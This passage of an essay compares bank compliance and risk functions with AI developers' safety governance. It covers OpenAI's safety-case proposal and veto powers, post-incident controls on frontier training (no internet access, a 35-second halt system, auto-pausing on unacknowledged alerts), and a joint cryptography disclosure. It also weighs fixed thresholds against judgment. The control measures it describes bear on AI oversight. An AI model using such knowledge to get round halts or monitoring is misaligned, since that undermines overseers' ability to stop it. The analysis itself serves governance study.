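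The same day, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence about a system's risks, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that it is hard to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review the document, including the head of safety, a research leader and the chief scientist, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the training would remain responsible for the safety case, and their performance reviews would take it into account.

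A veto for the head of safety would be a stronger power than the Basel Committee asks banks to give either compliance or risk management. The HSBC case supports a veto, because compliance officers in London knew about illegal payments but could not stop them. How well it works depends on whether the chief executive can replace a head of safety who uses it. Bank regulators addressed this problem by requiring the board to approve the removal of a chief risk officer.

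By November, OpenAI had turned part of its judgment into rules. OpenAI says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Another proposed rule would automatically pause a training run if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A compliance officer can check such rules using timestamped logs. Before the summer's incidents there were no such rules to check, and only someone thinking about what a model might do next could have proposed one.

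### Secret weaknesses in cryptography

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, announced that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies found them while testing unreleased models and told the US government before making the announcement. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, but both brought forward their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

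No law forbids a company from discovering a mathematical fact. OpenAI's governance framework puts a model in its highest tier for cyberattacks if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A weakness in the mathematics behind those systems is a related but different problem, and could matter more. A compliance officer could have asked whether export controls applied to the findings or whether the companies had to report them, but the answers would not have settled whom the companies should warn or how much they should reveal.

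Security researchers customarily tell the maker of a faulty product in private, often allow about 90 days for a repair, and then publish. The Basel Committee would count a market convention like this among the rules compliance officers should consider. But a widely used algorithm has no single maker, and replacing it everywhere can take years. If the companies had followed the custom strictly, they might have given criminals the method long before most users were safe. But users would have had less reason to replace the algorithm quickly if the companies had said nothing.

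This decision therefore needed people who could weigh risks, and the two companies had no similar past cases to draw on. It is too early to know whether they decided well. Another company and a government had seen the problem before the public announcement, a safeguard that OpenAI lacked in September.

### Judgment and fixed commitments

All three cases support putting the risk function in charge where rules are missing. Compliance officers at UBS had little reason to object to AAA-rated mortgage securities in 2006, just as those at an AI developer would have had little reason to object to an internet connection that no policy prohibited. A developer that waits for a rule will often act only after the first accident. Even applying a published threshold takes judgment, because someone has to interpret the tests. OpenAI describes its decisions about thresholds as a "holistic judgment" based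 on all the evidence.

The case against relying on judgment is that without loss data, people can bend it. Suppose that monitoring adds 20 percent to the cost of a $500 million training run, or $100 million, and could prevent an incident that would do $5 billion of harm. It is worth the money if it lowers the chance of the incident by more than

$100 million ÷ $5 billion = 2 percentage points.

The head of safety thinks it would lower the chance by 4 percentage points, and the head of research thinks by half a point. A clean record of 20 releases fits both estimates. At a bank, the two could check their estimates against thousands of past loans. Here the more senior or more persuasive person will probably win, and the head of research can point to a competitor that is about to release its own model. If something goes wrong, a regulator who wanted to apply a test like Britain's "reasonable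 steps" would find few competent peers to compare either of them with.

A fixed commitment avoids this argument. If the developer has promised to monitor every model above a certain capability, nobody has to prove that monitoring this one is worth $100 million. Employees and outsiders can see whether the company has kept the promise, and a compliance officer can object without estimating any probability. That may be why OpenAI made its monitoring mandatory instead of leaving it to each project's leader.

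Fixed commitments cover only the dangers people foresaw when writing them, so a commitment about biological weapons would not have helped with the cryptographic discoveries. A developer can also comply with the wording without serving its purpose, for example by training a model until it scores just below a threshold. And if defenses improve but the threshold stays the same, it can block a useful model that is no longer dangerous.

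The two approaches are easier to combine than the argument implies, because bad judgment does the most harm when it leads a developer to loosen a limit. A developer could let its head of safety tighten any threshold or stop any training run immediately, on judgment alone. Loosening a threshold would require the board's approval, a published explanation and a waiting period, and the change would not apply to any model already in training. California's law is weaker because it lets a developer make a material change to its framework first, then publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

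Such a rule would also give an AI developer a good reason to keep compliance separate from risk management. The head of safety would judge where to set a threshold, which requires knowledge of the models. A compliance officer would make sure that nobody loosened it without following the procedure, which mainly requires independence. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have added its new monitoring immediately in August 2026, but any change that made it easier for Astra to pass would have had to wait for a later model. However, a developer that had set a threshold badly might have to hold back a safe model for months while a competitor with no such rule released its own.
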